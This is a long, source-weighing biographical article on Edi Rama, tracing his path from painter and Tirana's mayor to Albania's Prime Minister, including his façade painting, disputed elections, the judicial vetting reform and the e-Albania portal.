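# Edi Rama: from painter and mayor of Tirana to Prime Minister of Albania

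## Painter, lecturer and Minister of Culture, up to 2000

Edi Rama (born in Tirana on 4 July 1964) is an Albanian painter and politician who has been Prime Minister of Albania since September 2013. He taught painting at the Academy of Arts in Tirana, the capital, before he entered government in 1998 as Minister of Culture, Youth and Sports. He became mayor of Tirana in 2000 and served for eleven years. He has led the Socialist Party, the country's main centre-left party, since 2005, and is the only Albanian Prime Minister to have won four terms in a row. The fourth began in September 2025 with a cabinet that included Diella, a software system. Rama gave it the title of minister and intended it to take over public tenders.

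### Albania under communism and after

Albania was a one-party communist state from the end of the Second World War until 1991. Its dictator, Enver Hoxha, ruled until his death in 1985. He broke with one foreign patron after another and eventually isolated the country almost completely. Until 1990 Albanians could go abroad only on official business.

Two parties have alternated in government since. The centre-right Democratic Party grew out of the student protests of December 1990, and Sali Berisha led it for much of its history. The Socialist Party is the successor of the old ruling party. Voters elect a 140-seat parliament, which chooses the Prime Minister. A majority is 71 seats.

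The Democrats won the election of 1992 and Berisha became president. Early in 1997 the pyramid schemes into which many Albanians had put their savings collapsed. Protest turned into armed revolt, above all in the southern port of Vlora. Soldiers abandoned their depots and civilians emptied them. That summer the Tirana curator Edi Muka repeated an estimate of about a million Kalashnikovs in circulation when the Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink interviewed him for the Institute of Network Cultures (*Interview with Edi Muka*). The Socialists under Fatos Nano won the election of June 1997 and took over a wrecked state. In *Cultural Policy in Albania*, a review for the Council of Europe, Inkei (2000) still put output per head at about $1,000 a year, the lowest in Europe.

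### Art school, teaching and the quarrel with Berisha

Rama grew up in the official art world of the dictatorship. His father, Kristaq Rama, made statues in the socialist-realist style; Church (1999), in *Don't cry for me, Albania*, called him Hoxha's favourite sculptor. Two established painters, Edi Hila and Danish Jukniu, encouraged Rama when he was a teenager. He attended the Jordan Misja art school in Tirana and enrolled at the Academy of Arts in 1982.

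Rama told the critic Jason Farago, in *Meet Edi Rama, Albania's artist prime minister*, that the last slide in the introductory art history course there was a Courbet of 1855. The lecturer then denounced Van Gogh and Picasso in front of a white wall, because the regime had banned their pictures. Rama, who is about two metres tall, played basketball for the national team partly so that he could visit museums. On his first trip, to Vienna in 1984, he walked to the Kunsthistorisches Museum and found it closed for the day. His next chance came five years later in Bremen, where he finally saw a Picasso in person.

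He stayed on at the academy after his degree. BMBWF's *Albanien* (2004), a curriculum vitae on file at Austria's education ministry, lists him as an assistant in painting classes from 1986 to 1988 and a painting teacher from 1990 to 1994. In the last phase of communist rule he organised open student meetings where speakers criticised the government. *Refleksione* ("Reflections"), a book he published with the writer Ardian Klosi, included essays from those meetings. Later accounts date the book to either 1991 or 1992, but 1992 is better supported because the Austrian CV, drawn up while Rama was minister, lists it under that year.

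Accounts of his part in the politics of 1990 conflict. In the usual account, he tried to influence the student protests and joined the circle that became the Democratic Party, then left after a quarrel with Berisha. Artdaily's *Paris-educated artist vows to redesign Albania* attributed the break to "ideological disputes". The BBC's Max Easterman (2000), in *Blowing up the bunkers in Albania*, wrote instead that Rama refused to get involved in the new democratic politics at all and criticised it from outside. Similarly, Rama later told the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist, in *Edi Rama and Anri Sala*, that he had never wanted to enter politics formally. *Rama vs. Rama*, published by the Albanian news site Exit, disputes this and says he had been trying to start a political career since 1990. A short, failed attempt to join fits most of these accounts, and it would also explain how Rama could later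 present himself as an outsider to a movement he had been in.

Nobody disputes that he turned against the Democrats once they governed. In the early 1990s he wrote a series of editorials against the Berisha government, according to LeftEast's *The Marvelous and the Everyday*. He also took part in public debates, always, he told Church, "as an artist, not as a politician". Church reported that he lost his job at the academy because of this.

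### Paris and the assault of January 1997

Rama moved to France in 1994 and tried to make a living as a painter. In 1995 and 1996 he had a fellowship at the Cité Internationale des Arts, a residence for artists in Paris. He shared a home in the city with Anri Sala, whom he had first taught to paint when Sala was ten and who has since become Albania's best-known artist. The two exhibited in several galleries. By then Rama had a respectable exhibition record for a painter from a country that had only just opened. The Austrian CV lists solo shows at the National Gallery in Tirana and in small galleries in London, Berlin, Frankfurt, Paris and Vilnius.

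In January 1997, weeks before the revolt, attackers badly beat Rama outside his house in Tirana while he was visiting home. The police never found them. Muka, a friend, told Lovink that July that Berisha's secret police had done it and that Rama survived only because of his size. Others also suspected the secret police, because Rama had criticised the government so loudly, but this remains a suspicion. Accounts also disagree about the date. Church placed the beating before Rama's move to Paris, and Lovink dated it to 1996 and gave it as the reason for his exile. The residency of 1995–96 is evidence against that order of events, because Rama was already living in France when he was beaten.

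### The drawings

Rama's work in the 1990s was often political, with Hoxha's concrete bunkers as a recurring image. He put their number at about 600,000 and argued that the fear they represented had survived the regime in the minds of politicians and intellectuals. He was already a minister when he prepared a work for the 1999 Venice Biennale, a tent made of drawings by children from Kosovo, with a video of the children's faces inside.

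The works that galleries now show are of a different kind, which he began making at the ministry to get through the day. "I couldn't find a way to survive these long meetings," he told Farago; drawing helped him to listen. He draws with coloured pens during meetings and phone calls, on whatever is on his desk, most often an A4 printout of his schedule. Dense knots of colour spread from the appointments into flowers, tendrils and monsters. He makes no plan and describes the process as automatic: "I wasn't drawing – my hand was." His palette became so wide because, as mayor, he kept pens within reach to mark up architects' drawings for Tirana's painted façades. Later he had the drawings printed as wallpaper for the Prime Minister's office.

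That wallpaper was shown in New York in November 2016. Marian Goodman Gallery's *Edi Rama* (2016) described the show as his first substantial solo exhibition in the United States. It included the drawings, new ceramics and a series in which Sala had worked on the backs of Rama's sheets. The biography on Marian Goodman Gallery's *Edi Rama* page also lists the Venice Biennale in 2003 and 2017. Nevada Museum of Art's *WORK* (2019) was his first solo show in an American museum. By late 2025 he had signed with the Berlin gallery Société, and Imam (2025), in *From politics to painting*, reported that visitors were surprised to come across a serving prime minister's work at Frieze London and Art Basel Paris.

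Critics have given different answers to whether the art would hang there without the office. Farago took the drawings seriously. He compared them with the automatic drawing of the surrealists Max Ernst and André Masson, and thought they reasserted the individuality of a man whose job is to represent others. The art historian Michael Fried rejected the word "doodles" and called them true improvisations, like a saxophonist's, though he wrote this for a museum that was exhibiting them, and the gallery that sells them reprinted it. afterart's *It's very exciting to talk about artist-run countries* (2020) instead criticised the admirers, arguing that the Western art world likes its artist-politicians small and far away, in places it can treat as laboratories for its own debates.

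A critic at Exit made the more practical objection that Rama, in his early years as Prime Minister, timed exhibition openings to coincide with official trips. His 2015 Hong Kong show did run alongside a trade forum he was attending. The New York exhibition is a weaker example, since it opened on 11 November and heads of government gather at the United Nations in September. The critic conceded that the later exhibitions had lost this political side and become ordinary shows by a mid-career artist.

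### The Ministry of Culture, 1998–2000

Rama came back to Tirana in the spring of 1998 for his father's funeral and planned to stay five days. Nano, the Prime Minister, was reshuffling his cabinet and offered him Arta Dade's post as culture minister. He accepted at once, without joining the Socialist Party. Rama's preface to the ministry's guide to cultural policy, which the Council of Europe printed with Inkei's review, dates the appointment to the end of April. Some reference works give October 1998, but that is when the next cabinet, under Pandeli Majko, took office.

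The cabinet changed after order broke down again in September 1998. After a Democratic deputy was killed, armed supporters of Berisha seized state buildings and the television station. Once the government had retaken the station, Rama went on air and said whom he held responsible. He received death threats by telephone and, according to Muka, spent some time in hiding.

He began by reorganising the ministry, which in July 1998 gained directorates for heritage and for books and a unit to fund artistic projects. He replaced older officials with young people from the arts and fined staff who missed deadlines. The size of his budget is unclear. He told Church that he had £800,000 a year, including salaries, but the budget tables for 2000 add up to about 9.25 million euros, two-fifths of it for sport. The two figures cannot cover the same things, and Inkei, who collected the tables, warned that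 official documents regularly contradicted one another.

Rama did a fair amount of work as minister, though most accounts of these years dwell on his bright clothes. The largest project was Butrint, an ancient city on the southern coast and at the time Albania's only World Heritage site. After looters damaged it in 1997, UNESCO placed it on its list of endangered sites and asked for proper management. The ministry set up a management office in 1998 and fixed the boundaries of a national park around the ruins in 1999, partly to keep out developers who wanted the empty shore for mass tourism. Inkei considered it one of the rare cases in which the state, international bodies and a private foundation cooperated. He also noticed that the office did not appear in any version of the ministry's budget.

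State investment in monuments totalled less than 5 million leks from 1992 to 1997. It rose to 64 million (about half a million euros) in 1998, although that budget year had started before Rama arrived, and fell to 24 million in 1999. In November 1999, on his own initiative, he opened a pavilion of some sixty Orthodox icons by the National Historical Museum. He also put 9 million leks, about $60,000, into the Millennium, a private cinema in Tirana that showed Hollywood films. It was the first cinema to open in Albania since communism, though he liked to call it the country's first. Albania had 65 cinemas running in 1991, of which about 25 were left.

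Rama backed a sharp turn towards the international scene in the visual arts. The National Gallery's annual exhibition had been open to all artists and showed some 350 works; from 1998 foreign curators cut it to 65. Some of the credit belongs to the gallery's director, Gezim Qendro, who had set out this policy when he won his post under the previous minister. Rama also worked with well-known curators to prepare an international biennale for Tirana, which he later called the "biennial without money". A new fund supported 125 projects in 1999, with an average grant of nearly 600,000 leks. Rama chaired the committee that chose the projects and supplied some of the ideas, and Inkei recommended that the ministry consider putting more distance between the politician and the grants.

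The hardest fight was over jobs. The theatre law of February 2000 ended the permanent posts of actors, singers and dancers, put performers on contracts, and separated the companies from the buildings they played in. Demonstrations and a hunger strike followed, and newspapers and some politicians of the governing camp took the artists' side. For a while it looked as though the bill would fail and Rama would lose his post. Then the protests died down and parliament passed the law almost unchanged; Inkei could not work out why. At the Opera, Easterman heard the case for the reform from Zana Cela, the director, who had dismissed a number of musicians. She said the house had been down to eight performances a year, and the remaining players now had to give at least two a week. Her figures are those of an interested party, and the musicians she had dismissed accused her of having more beauty than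 brains. Easterman also reported, without saying who made it, the more general accusation that Rama's appointees were mere stooges who did exactly what he wanted. "We had to win, and we did," Rama said. He wanted other ministers to see that they could take unpopular decisions and survive.

His reception was therefore mixed. In the preface to the guide, he counted hundreds of newspaper articles attacking him personally, most of which accused him of destroying Albanian culture. He blamed his own tactical mistake of describing the state of the institutions too frankly. People in the country towns asked Easterman why the money could not go to a football pitch or a decent cinema for them. Inkei was mostly an admirer. He thought the aims were clear and the choice of a few priorities sensible, and outside Tirana he saw no sign that grants depended on party loyalty. But he found that the ministry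 worked by word of mouth and grand projects, kept poor records and had no plan for handing responsibilities to the towns. He described the policy as the product of one charismatic man and doubted that it would outlast him.

Rama's last big project as minister was to restore the centre of Tirana, with its Italian ministry buildings of the 1930s. The government declared the main boulevard a national monument, which let the ministry's institute start renovation there. In a television interview in 2000, Rama argued that one can always build skyscrapers but can never replace a historic centre. Exit held those words against him twenty years later, when his government demolished the National Theatre. City hall was on bad terms with the ministry and stayed out of its initiatives or opposed them. In October 2000 Rama ran for mayor and won.

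## Mayor of Tirana, 2000–2011

Rama stood for mayor on 1 October 2000 as an independent with Socialist backing, against the Democrats' nominee, Besnik Mustafaj, a writer and diplomat. Rama won 57% of the vote, enough to avoid a run-off, and took office ten days later. Chénard and Bucci (2000), in *Report on the local government elections in Albania*, told the Council of Europe that the Central Election Commission had accepted results from Tirana without the required signatures or the number of invalid ballots. The local press then reported a rumour of 100,000 invalid votes in the city, while the commission's chairman put the number at 8,000 to 10,000. OSCE/ODIHR's *Local Government Elections 1 and 15 October 2000* (2000), the final report of the observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, lists irregularities across the country but none large enough to change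 the general outcome.

### The city he took over

Tirana had about 290,000 inhabitants in 1990 and an estimated 700,000 in 2000. The newcomers built wherever they found room. Rowland's *The mayor who brought colour to Albania* describes new buildings going up unchecked while nobody fixed the roads, the power cables or the sewers. Kiosks and shacks covered the green areas of the centre, including the main park and the banks of the Lana, the small river that runs through it. No part of the city had full street lighting.

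Rama had very little money to deal with this. In *Take back your city with paint*, a TEDx talk in Thessaloniki in January 2012, he said the budget he found "amounted to zero comma something". The talk is the fullest statement of what he thought he was doing as mayor. He gave it as leader of the opposition, half a year after losing the job, and admitted that he was there partly to campaign.

### The demolitions

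The city first cleared the public land in the centre. Crews demolished the kiosks, bars and houses along the Lana and in the parks, then laid grass and planted trees in their place. By Rama's own figures, over eleven years the city removed 123,000 tons of concrete from the riverbanks, demolished more than 5,000 illegal buildings up to eight storeys high, and planted 55,000 trees and bushes. Some reference works put the number of demolished buildings only in the hundreds, and the difference may depend on whether every kiosk is counted. Rama also introduced a "green tax", which he said all businesses paid regularly.

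Clearing land on this scale must have displeased the people who made a living on it. The Irish Times article *Mayor's passion for paint a bold metaphor for change in Albania* reported that Rama had enemies in business and the political establishment, had been shot at and regularly received death threats.

One group of kiosks belonged to the administration. Anyone who needed a certificate had to queue outdoors at two small windows in two metal boxes. People paid to jump the queue, and the clerk would reach out of the dark window and search their papers for the bribe. Rama told an audience that replacing the clerks every week would have changed nothing, because "It's about system, it's about organization." He told a German official at the World Bank that German civil servants would take bribes too if they had to work in those holes. He had the kiosks removed and built a bright reception hall,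 with an online system to control how staff handled requests. By 2004 he was assuring the BBC that bribes were a thing of the past. He was not a neutral judge of that, but his view that bribery came from poor organization is sensible, and he kept returning to it.

### The painted façades

The painting began with an ordinary grey apartment block on Rruga e Durrësit, one of the main streets in the centre. Workers had already restored some of the Italian ministry buildings nearby in their original colours. The block was under scaffolding for a few weeks, and its front was painted with squares and other shapes in strong colours. More houses on the street followed, then street after street in the centre.

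Sources disagree about when the façade painting began. IABR's *Re-inventing the Wheel* (2007), an essay that Rama signed for the architecture biennale in Rotterdam, dates the first façade to "around the year 2000", just after his election. Lenja's *How Rama built his power in Albania* gives the early 2000s. Some reference works give 2004, which is too late, because the 2003 Tirana Biennale already had a section devoted to continuing the project.

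Rama chose the colours himself at first. The European Union funded the first building. According to a story Rama told in Thessaloniki, traffic stopped when the orange paint appeared, and a crowd gathered as if there had been an accident. The French official in charge of the funds rushed over and threatened to block them because the colours did not meet European standards. Rama answered that the surroundings did not meet them either, and threatened to hold a press conference in the street and compare the official to the censors of socialist realism. When the official asked for a compromise, Rama refused, saying that "compromise in colors is gray". The anecdote is polished, and Rama is its only source.

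The city polled residents about the painted buildings, and 63% of those who answered liked them while 37% did not. Half of those who disliked them still wanted the work to continue. If everyone who liked them also wanted this, about four in five respondents were in favour of continuing. Rama called it the most fascinating poll he had ever seen, but he did not give the sample size or say how the city chose the sample.

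In 2003 Obrist and Anri Sala, the friend Rama had lived with in Paris, curated the façade section of the second Tirana Biennale. They took over the project from the mayor and gave whole blocks to established international artists. That year Sala also made *Dammi i Colori* ("Give me the colours"), a video of about fifteen minutes. The camera moves through the city, mostly at night, past brightly lit façades and broken ground, while Rama explains off-screen what he is trying to do. The film made the project famous in the art world, and it also shows how much besides the walls still needed work.

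### Can paint change how people behave?

Rama argued in the IABR essay that after communism, people who had been forced to share everything cared only for what they owned. They rebuilt their flats but ignored the outside of the building, and they used the street for private profit. In his account, a façade in loud colours gave them something in common to argue about, whether they liked it or not. Through arguing, they began to see the street as partly theirs, and then to look after it. They dropped less litter, and they started to pay their taxes because they could see where the money went. In Thessaloniki he added that beauty had acted "as a guardsman" where the police and the state were missing, and that crime had fallen.

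He supported this with a story about a shopkeeper and his wife who were replacing their metal shutter with a glass front. They told him the street was safer now. When he asked whether there were more policemen, they said no, but there were colours, streetlights, trees and new pavement without potholes.

The couple's list is the main problem for the theory, because lamps, paving and trees arrived in the same streets at about the same time as the paint, and good lighting is a more obvious reason to feel safe at night than painted walls. Rama gave no crime figures. On taxes, he reported that the city's revenue in 2005 was six times that of 2000, but the number of businesses tripled over the same years, so revenue per business only about doubled. Parliament had also begun to give municipalities more powers in 2000, which by itself may have increased revenue.

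The favourable outside accounts do not settle the matter. In *Edi Rama, artista e primo ministro*, Boeri, a Milanese architect who later drew up a general plan for Tirana, credited the colours with breaking people's resignation about shared space within months, but this is an impression. It is easier to accept a weaker version of Rama's claim, that repairing public space changed how people treated it, and that paint was the cheapest part of the repair and the part everyone noticed. Rama sometimes came close to saying this himself, conceding that the paint "did not feed children" or tend the sick, but that it let people see that things could be done differently.

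### The master plan, Skanderbeg Square and the World Mayor prize

The second phase focused on construction. In 2004 Rama signed a new master plan for the city, which Tham (2011) described in *Tirana's Painted Walls* as the starting point for a series of prominent architectural competitions. The French firm Architecture-Studio had planned the centre, with a group of towers around Skanderbeg Square, the city's main square, then mostly a traffic roundabout. In 2008 the Belgian office 51N4E, working with Sala, won the competition to redesign the square for pedestrians. Work had begun when Rama lost office, but his successor stopped it, and the city did not complete the square until 2017, under another Socialist mayor.

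Rama's reputation abroad was at its height in these years. In 2004 he won the first World Mayor prize, which the organisation City Mayors awards based on public nominations and votes, so it is better evidence of his popularity than of the state of Tirana's services. Time (2005) credited him with transforming his hometown and much of the country's politics, and Metropolis' *Colorful Revolution* called him Albania's most popular and effective leader.

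### The critics

The most common complaint in Albania was that painting walls was not real change. Roads, water and power mattered more to most people than façades, and painting an apartment block left its old pipes in place. Rama replied that the painting had always been political as well as artistic, a way to act with almost no budget, and that paving and lighting came with it.

The high-rises are harder to defend. Tham, a Swedish architect, had no doubt that Rama had changed the city, but by 2011 he thought it looked like any fast-growing city in the Middle East. Developers were replacing the green villa neighbourhoods, one by one, with tall blocks. Rama had made his name by clearing illegal buildings, and the legal ones that followed were often much bigger. They were also hard to reconcile with his warning, as a minister, about skyscrapers and historic centres. The competitions gave the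 city some say over what the new buildings looked like but did little to protect the villas.

Building permits were very valuable in a city growing this fast, and opponents alleged that city hall did favours for builders. In December 2003 Rama complained to a Council of Europe delegation that the opposition was slandering him and his family with accusations of corruption and wanted a parliamentary inquiry. Mildon (2004), in *Report on the local by-elections in Tirana (Albania)*, quoted him as calling this "nothing but a witch hunt". The accusations call for caution because they came from a party trying to remove him, but his reply did not answer them.

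Others found him arrogant, a criticism he largely accepted. "Things can change only through strong personalities," he told the BBC, adding that he was not good at supporting ignorance and mediocrity and that nobody was perfect.

afterart describes a later public discussion of Rama's art at which a questioner named Pira challenged his foreign admirers, asking how many people in the room knew anything of his politics beyond "painting the town". Pira said the art had "art-washed" the rest of his record. The criticism has some merit, since most foreign journalists came to see the façades.

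### Re-election in 2003 and 2007

Rama joined the Socialist Party in 2003 and ran that October against Spartak Ngjela, a lawyer backed by the Democrats and their allies. He won clearly, but the result was not final until the end of the year. According to Rama, Democratic members of the polling commissions saw the figures and walked out without signing the official reports. Berisha complained that 8,500 names were missing from the voter lists. On 8 December the Court of Appeal annulled the vote in 118 polling stations. Rama said that 90% of these stations had voted for him and that someone had evidently manipulated the court. The Central Election Commission thought the judges had ruled under great political pressure, but accepted the ruling as binding. Only about 23% of voters turned out for the re-run on 28 December. In the combined result, Rama had 58.86% and Ngjela 37.82%.

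By the next election, in February 2007, Rama had led the Socialist Party for more than a year. He beat Sokol Olldashi, a former interior minister, by some 98,000 votes to 76,000, according to Tirana Times' *Socialist leader officially declared Tirana mayor* (2007). Tirana Times reported in *Elections, Opposition Wins in Tirana, Big Cities* (2007) that he thanked his allies after the vote, especially Ilir Meta's smaller party, the Socialist Movement for Integration. International observers criticized both sides and concluded that the elections had only partly met democratic standards.

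Rama campaigned on his record as mayor. 032c's *Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama's Surrealist Bureaucracy* recounts that he announced a book, *Edi Rama 2000–2009*, on national radio two weeks before the parliamentary election of June 2009.

### The defeat of 2011

In May 2011 Rama ran for a fourth term against Lulzim Basha, who had been interior minister in Berisha's government. Meta's party now governed with the Democrats. The mood was bitter because four people had been shot dead at a Socialist protest in January.

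Each voter in Tirana received four ballots, one each for the city mayor, city council, borough mayor and borough council, and had to put each in a separate box. The counting teams opened the city boxes first and finished on 14 May. OSCE/ODIHR's *Local Government Elections 8 May 2011* (2011) gives the preliminary result as 124,623 votes for Rama and 124,613 for Basha, a lead of ten votes, and Rama declared victory.

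The teams then opened the borough boxes and found ballots for the city mayor inside. The Democrats wanted these counted, arguing that the voter's intention was clear. The Socialists replied that counting teams had always treated such ballots as invalid, including in this election. Both had a point, since the electoral code contained no rule on misplaced ballots, but the teams had apparently learned in training to reject them and seem to have done so throughout the country.

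On 18 May the Central Election Commission voted 4–3, along party lines, to open boxes and count the misplaced ballots itself. Socialist supporters, including many members of parliament, tried to force their way into the building. The first 20 boxes yielded 60 votes for mayor, 46 of them for Basha, according to OSCE/ODIHR's *Post-Election Interim Report* (2011). By 23 May the commission had gone through 117 boxes and declared Basha the winner by 124,786 to 124,705. Most accounts give this margin of 81 votes, but on 13 June the Electoral College, the court for election disputes, annulled the result and ordered the commission to open the remaining 1,793 boxes. On 25 June the commission announced a final margin of 93 votes.

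The observers severely criticized the commission for counting some of the misplaced ballots but not all, after the preliminary result was known, and without first issuing a decision that anyone could challenge in court. This gave the impression that the commission's majority was acting for the government. The observers also found the court's rulings contradictory. The official result contained 870 more votes than there were signatures on the voter lists, and the commission refused to investigate. This discrepancy is more than nine times the final margin, so the count cannot show which of the two men had more support.

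Rama's last appeals failed, and Basha took over as mayor on 25 July. That November Rama published *Kurban* ("Sacrifice"), a book of notes and recollections from his eleven years in city hall.

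## Leader of the Socialist Party and three terms as Prime Minister, 2005–2025

Rama first ran for the Socialist leadership in 2003, the year he joined the party, and came last with 41 votes. Fatos Nano, who had brought Rama into government in 1998, kept the post with 456 votes, and Rexhep Meidani, a former President of Albania, received 61. In 2004 Ilir Meta, a former Socialist prime minister, left to found the Socialist Movement for Integration and took part of the left's vote with him. Berisha's Democrats won the parliamentary election of July 2005, and Nano resigned. On 10 October the party delegates chose Rama over Meidani as leader by 297 votes to 151.

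Rama remained mayor and led the opposition without a seat in parliament. He replaced many of the party's influential figures with younger people loyal to him. His platform borrowed from Tony Blair's New Labour and promised a "third direction" beyond left and right. But he had little control over the party's deputies, who had won their seats under Nano. In July 2007 he wanted the opposition to boycott the election of a new president, but a few of its deputies voted anyway, and the Democrats' candidate, Bamir Topi, was elected with 85 votes, one more than he needed.

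### The party lists of 2008

In April 2008 Rama and Berisha, who agreed on little else, together pushed constitutional amendments through parliament. Until then voters had elected 100 of the 140 deputies in single-member constituencies, and the other 40 came from party lists. There was a fair case for changing this system, because in 2005 both big parties had steered their supporters' list votes to small allies, which won far more seats than their real support justified.

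The new system divided all 140 seats among twelve regions. Each party submitted a ranked list of candidates for each region, and voters could not change the order. If a party won ten seats in a region, the first ten candidates on its list entered parliament. A popular local politician could once win a constituency even on bad terms with the party leader, but now needed a high place on a list that the leader drew up. A deputy who voted against the leader risked a place too low to win a seat at the next election.

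The regions also hurt small parties. In a region with three seats, a party can be sure of winning one only if it gets more than a quarter of the vote. Meta's party protested, as did President Topi, whose office lost powers. A simple majority of 71 could now elect a president in the last rounds of voting, so a government no longer needed anyone else's consent to choose one. Parliament has since partly opened the lists, but Lenja (2025), in *Albanian Parliamentary Election*, still considered them a main reason nobody could challenge either party's chairman.

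After the Socialist Party lost the 2009 election, the deputies Ben Blushi and Arben Malaj wanted a rule that a defeated leader must resign. Tirana Times reported that Rama resisted this but described their dissent as proof of how democratic the party had become. The party held its last competitive leadership contest that year. Its statute required another in 2013, and Rama admitted in March 2016 that skipping it had been a violation, according to Tirana Times' *SP leader admits statute violated as party faction emerges* (2016). He then asked the members whether a chairman who wins a general election should stay on automatically. By the party's own count, 84% of them voted and over 95% said yes. Blushi left that year and founded a party that won no seats.

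### From defeat to government, 2009–2013

The 2008 deal led to Rama's defeat in the next election, in June 2009. Meta's party, Rama's ally in the 2007 mayoral race, saw the new system as a threat to its existence and ran separately. The Democrats and their allies won 70 seats, one short of a majority, and the Socialists and their allies won 66. Meta's party won four and backed Berisha. Those four seats would have brought Rama only to 70, so he had lost his best chance before the vote, when the two parties failed to run together.

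The Socialists alleged fraud, above all in the district of Fier, and demanded that the authorities open the ballot boxes, but the courts refused. The party boycotted parliament for months. In the spring of 2010 some 200 Socialists, including about twenty deputies, went on hunger strike in tents on Tirana's main boulevard. They ended it after nearly three weeks, when leaders of the European Parliament offered to mediate, but the boxes stayed closed. The dispute probably contributed to the EU's refusal to make Albania a candidate for membership that year.

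In January 2011 a television channel broadcast a secretly filmed video in which Meta, by then deputy prime minister, appeared to discuss payments for public contracts with the economy minister, Dritan Prifti. Meta denied wrongdoing and resigned; the Supreme Court later acquitted him. The Socialists called a protest outside the Prime Minister's office for 21 January. Part of the crowd attacked the police lines, and members of the Republican Guard, which protects government buildings, opened fire. Four protesters died. Berisha accused Rama of attempting a coup. Rama denied this and blamed Berisha for the deaths. The guards had shot unarmed people, and nobody produced convincing evidence of a plan to seize power.

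A few months later Rama lost the mayoralty, which left him free to concentrate on the party. In April 2013 he brought Meta into his coalition. The alliance was awkward because the four protesters had died at a demonstration against Meta's alleged corruption, but the electoral arithmetic favoured it. The coalition won the election of 23 June 2013 by a landslide, with more than 80 seats. Berisha resigned as leader of his party, Meta became speaker of parliament and Rama became Prime Minister that September. He promised to restore public order, revive the economy, rebuild state institutions and bring Albania closer to the EU.

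### The justice reform

A policy brief by Puka for the College of Europe put public trust in Albanian courts at 4% before the reform. In July 2016, after months of pressure from the EU and the United States, parliament unanimously passed constitutional amendments that rebuilt the whole judicial system. The vetting law followed that summer.

Vetting examined about 800 judges, prosecutors and legal advisers on their wealth, their possible links to organised crime and the quality of their work. Each had to declare their property and show where the money had come from. This reversed the usual burden of proof, so a judge who could not explain a flat or a bank deposit could be dismissed for life without a criminal conviction. A commission decided each case after a hearing. The judge could appeal to a special chamber, and so could a public commissioner, who acted in the public interest when the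 commission had been too lenient. Foreign observers followed the cases throughout.

The first commission worked from February 2018 to November 2024. ATA's *Independent Qualification Commission completes vetting process of judges and prosecutors* (2024) reports that it made 805 decisions, confirming 373 people in office and dismissing 268; many of the others had resigned before a ruling. The appeals made the result harsher. *Overview of the activity of vetting bodies until 06 March 2026* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), counts 412 appeal decisions, of which 302 upheld the first ruling and 54 dismissed someone the commission had confirmed. By Puka's count, 462 of 802 magistrates lost or left their posts.

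The same reform created SPAK, which started work in December 2019. It combines special prosecutors with their own investigation bureau, and neither the government nor the Prosecutor General may instruct it. It handles corruption, organised crime and any crime that a president, prime minister, minister or deputy is suspected of committing. Its prosecutors can ask special courts for wiretaps, property seizures and pretrial detention, but they need parliament's consent to arrest a deputy. Staff and their close relatives must let the state monitor their bank accounts and communications.

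SPAK targeted politicians on both sides. Lenja lists among its targets a former health minister and a former environment minister from Rama's governments, his former deputy prime minister Arben Ahmetaj, and dozens of mayors and senior officials. Berisha spent almost a year under house arrest, and Meta was arrested in October 2024. SPAK later charged Erion Veliaj, the Socialist mayor of Tirana, and Belinda Balluku, another deputy prime minister. This was a very large change for Albania, where powerful people had rarely needed to fear prosecution.

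Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, praised the investigations in its *BTI 2026 Country Report* (2026), which assesses the country up to January 2025, but noted that convictions had yet to follow. Vetting had led to only 19 referrals for prosecution, and the foundation asked why nobody had properly investigated the other 330 or so people who had been removed. Too few judges remained, and the backlog grew. Berisha and Meta openly opposed the vetting. Albanian Times reported in *Albania’s ‘Vetting Commission’ concludes after 7 years of judicial reform* that 130 dismissed magistrates had gone to the European Court of Human Rights, where one had so far won reinstatement.

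Rama deserves part of the credit, because his majority wrote the reform into law and left it in place when it affected his own ministers. He was also under heavy pressure to do so. In November 2016 the EU required progress on vetting before it would open membership talks, and foreign governments paid for and supervised much of the work. Bertelsmann Stiftung considered this dependence a weakness and doubted that Albanian institutions could protect the results once those governments withdrew.

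### Public services on e-Albania

Rama also moved most government services online. The e-Albania portal was small when he took office. On 1 May 2022 the government closed the counters for most services and accepted applications only online. It said that 95% of services, more than 1,200, were available on the portal. Officials are supposed to obtain certificates from other offices electronically, so that citizens no longer have to carry papers between offices. As with the metal kiosks in Tirana, the aim was to give clerks no chance to ask for bribes.

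The 95% figure is the share of services that people can apply for online. It does not measure how quickly or honestly officials decide each case. People without a computer, many of them old, had to ask relatives or pay an internet shop to apply for them. But the portal greatly reduced queuing for simple certificates, and Bertelsmann Stiftung counted digital services among the country's notable advances.

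AKSHI, the National Agency for Information Society, runs the portal and the government's data centre. In 2017 the government also put AKSHI in charge of the ministries' computer staff and of buying their systems. This made the registers easier to connect and concentrated the technology, the data and a large share of IT contracts in one agency under the Prime Minister's Office. SPAK later brought a case against AKSHI's managers over tenders.

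The risks became obvious on 15 July 2022, eleven weeks after the counters closed, when hackers attacked the government's network and AKSHI took e-Albania and other sites offline. Investigators from Microsoft and the FBI attributed the attack to the Iranian state. The intruders had entered about fourteen months earlier through a server with a known security flaw, copied e-mails, and finally released programs that encrypted files and wiped disks. The probable motive was that Albania shelters some 3,000 members of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group.

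Iran denied responsibility. Rama broke off diplomatic relations on 7 September and gave the embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Days later a second attack hit the border police's computers. Rama maintained that the July attack had failed, since the systems were running again and no data had been permanently lost. Microsoft estimated that the attackers damaged less than a tenth of the network, which supports his account of the damage. But the hackers had also stolen material, which they published in batches over the following months. Prosecutors sought house arrest for five officials, whom they accused of neglecting basic security.

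### Cannabis, wiretaps and incinerators

In June 2014 hundreds of police stormed Lazarat, a southern village where growers had produced cannabis openly for years and shot at anyone who interfered. The operation won Rama praise abroad. Cultivation then spread over much of the country, and in 2016 the police destroyed about 2.5 million plants. The opposition said that growers on this scale must have had protection from the police and the interior ministry. Rama replied that his government had attacked a business that Berisha's government had tolerated, and that the number of destroyed plants proved it. That number would also rise if growers planted more, but cultivation did fall sharply after 2016.

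Saimir Tahiri was interior minister from 2013 to March 2017. That October, Italian police arrested relatives of his for smuggling cannabis, and his name came up on police wiretaps. Albanian prosecutors asked parliament to let them arrest him. The Socialist majority refused but allowed the investigation to continue, and Rama put Tahiri out of the parliamentary group. In 2019 a court acquitted Tahiri of drug trafficking but convicted him of abuse of office and gave him a sentence he could serve on probation. In 2022 an appeal court changed the sentence to three years and four months in prison. The verdict shows that the minister responsible for stopping the trade had abused his office, but not that the government organised it.

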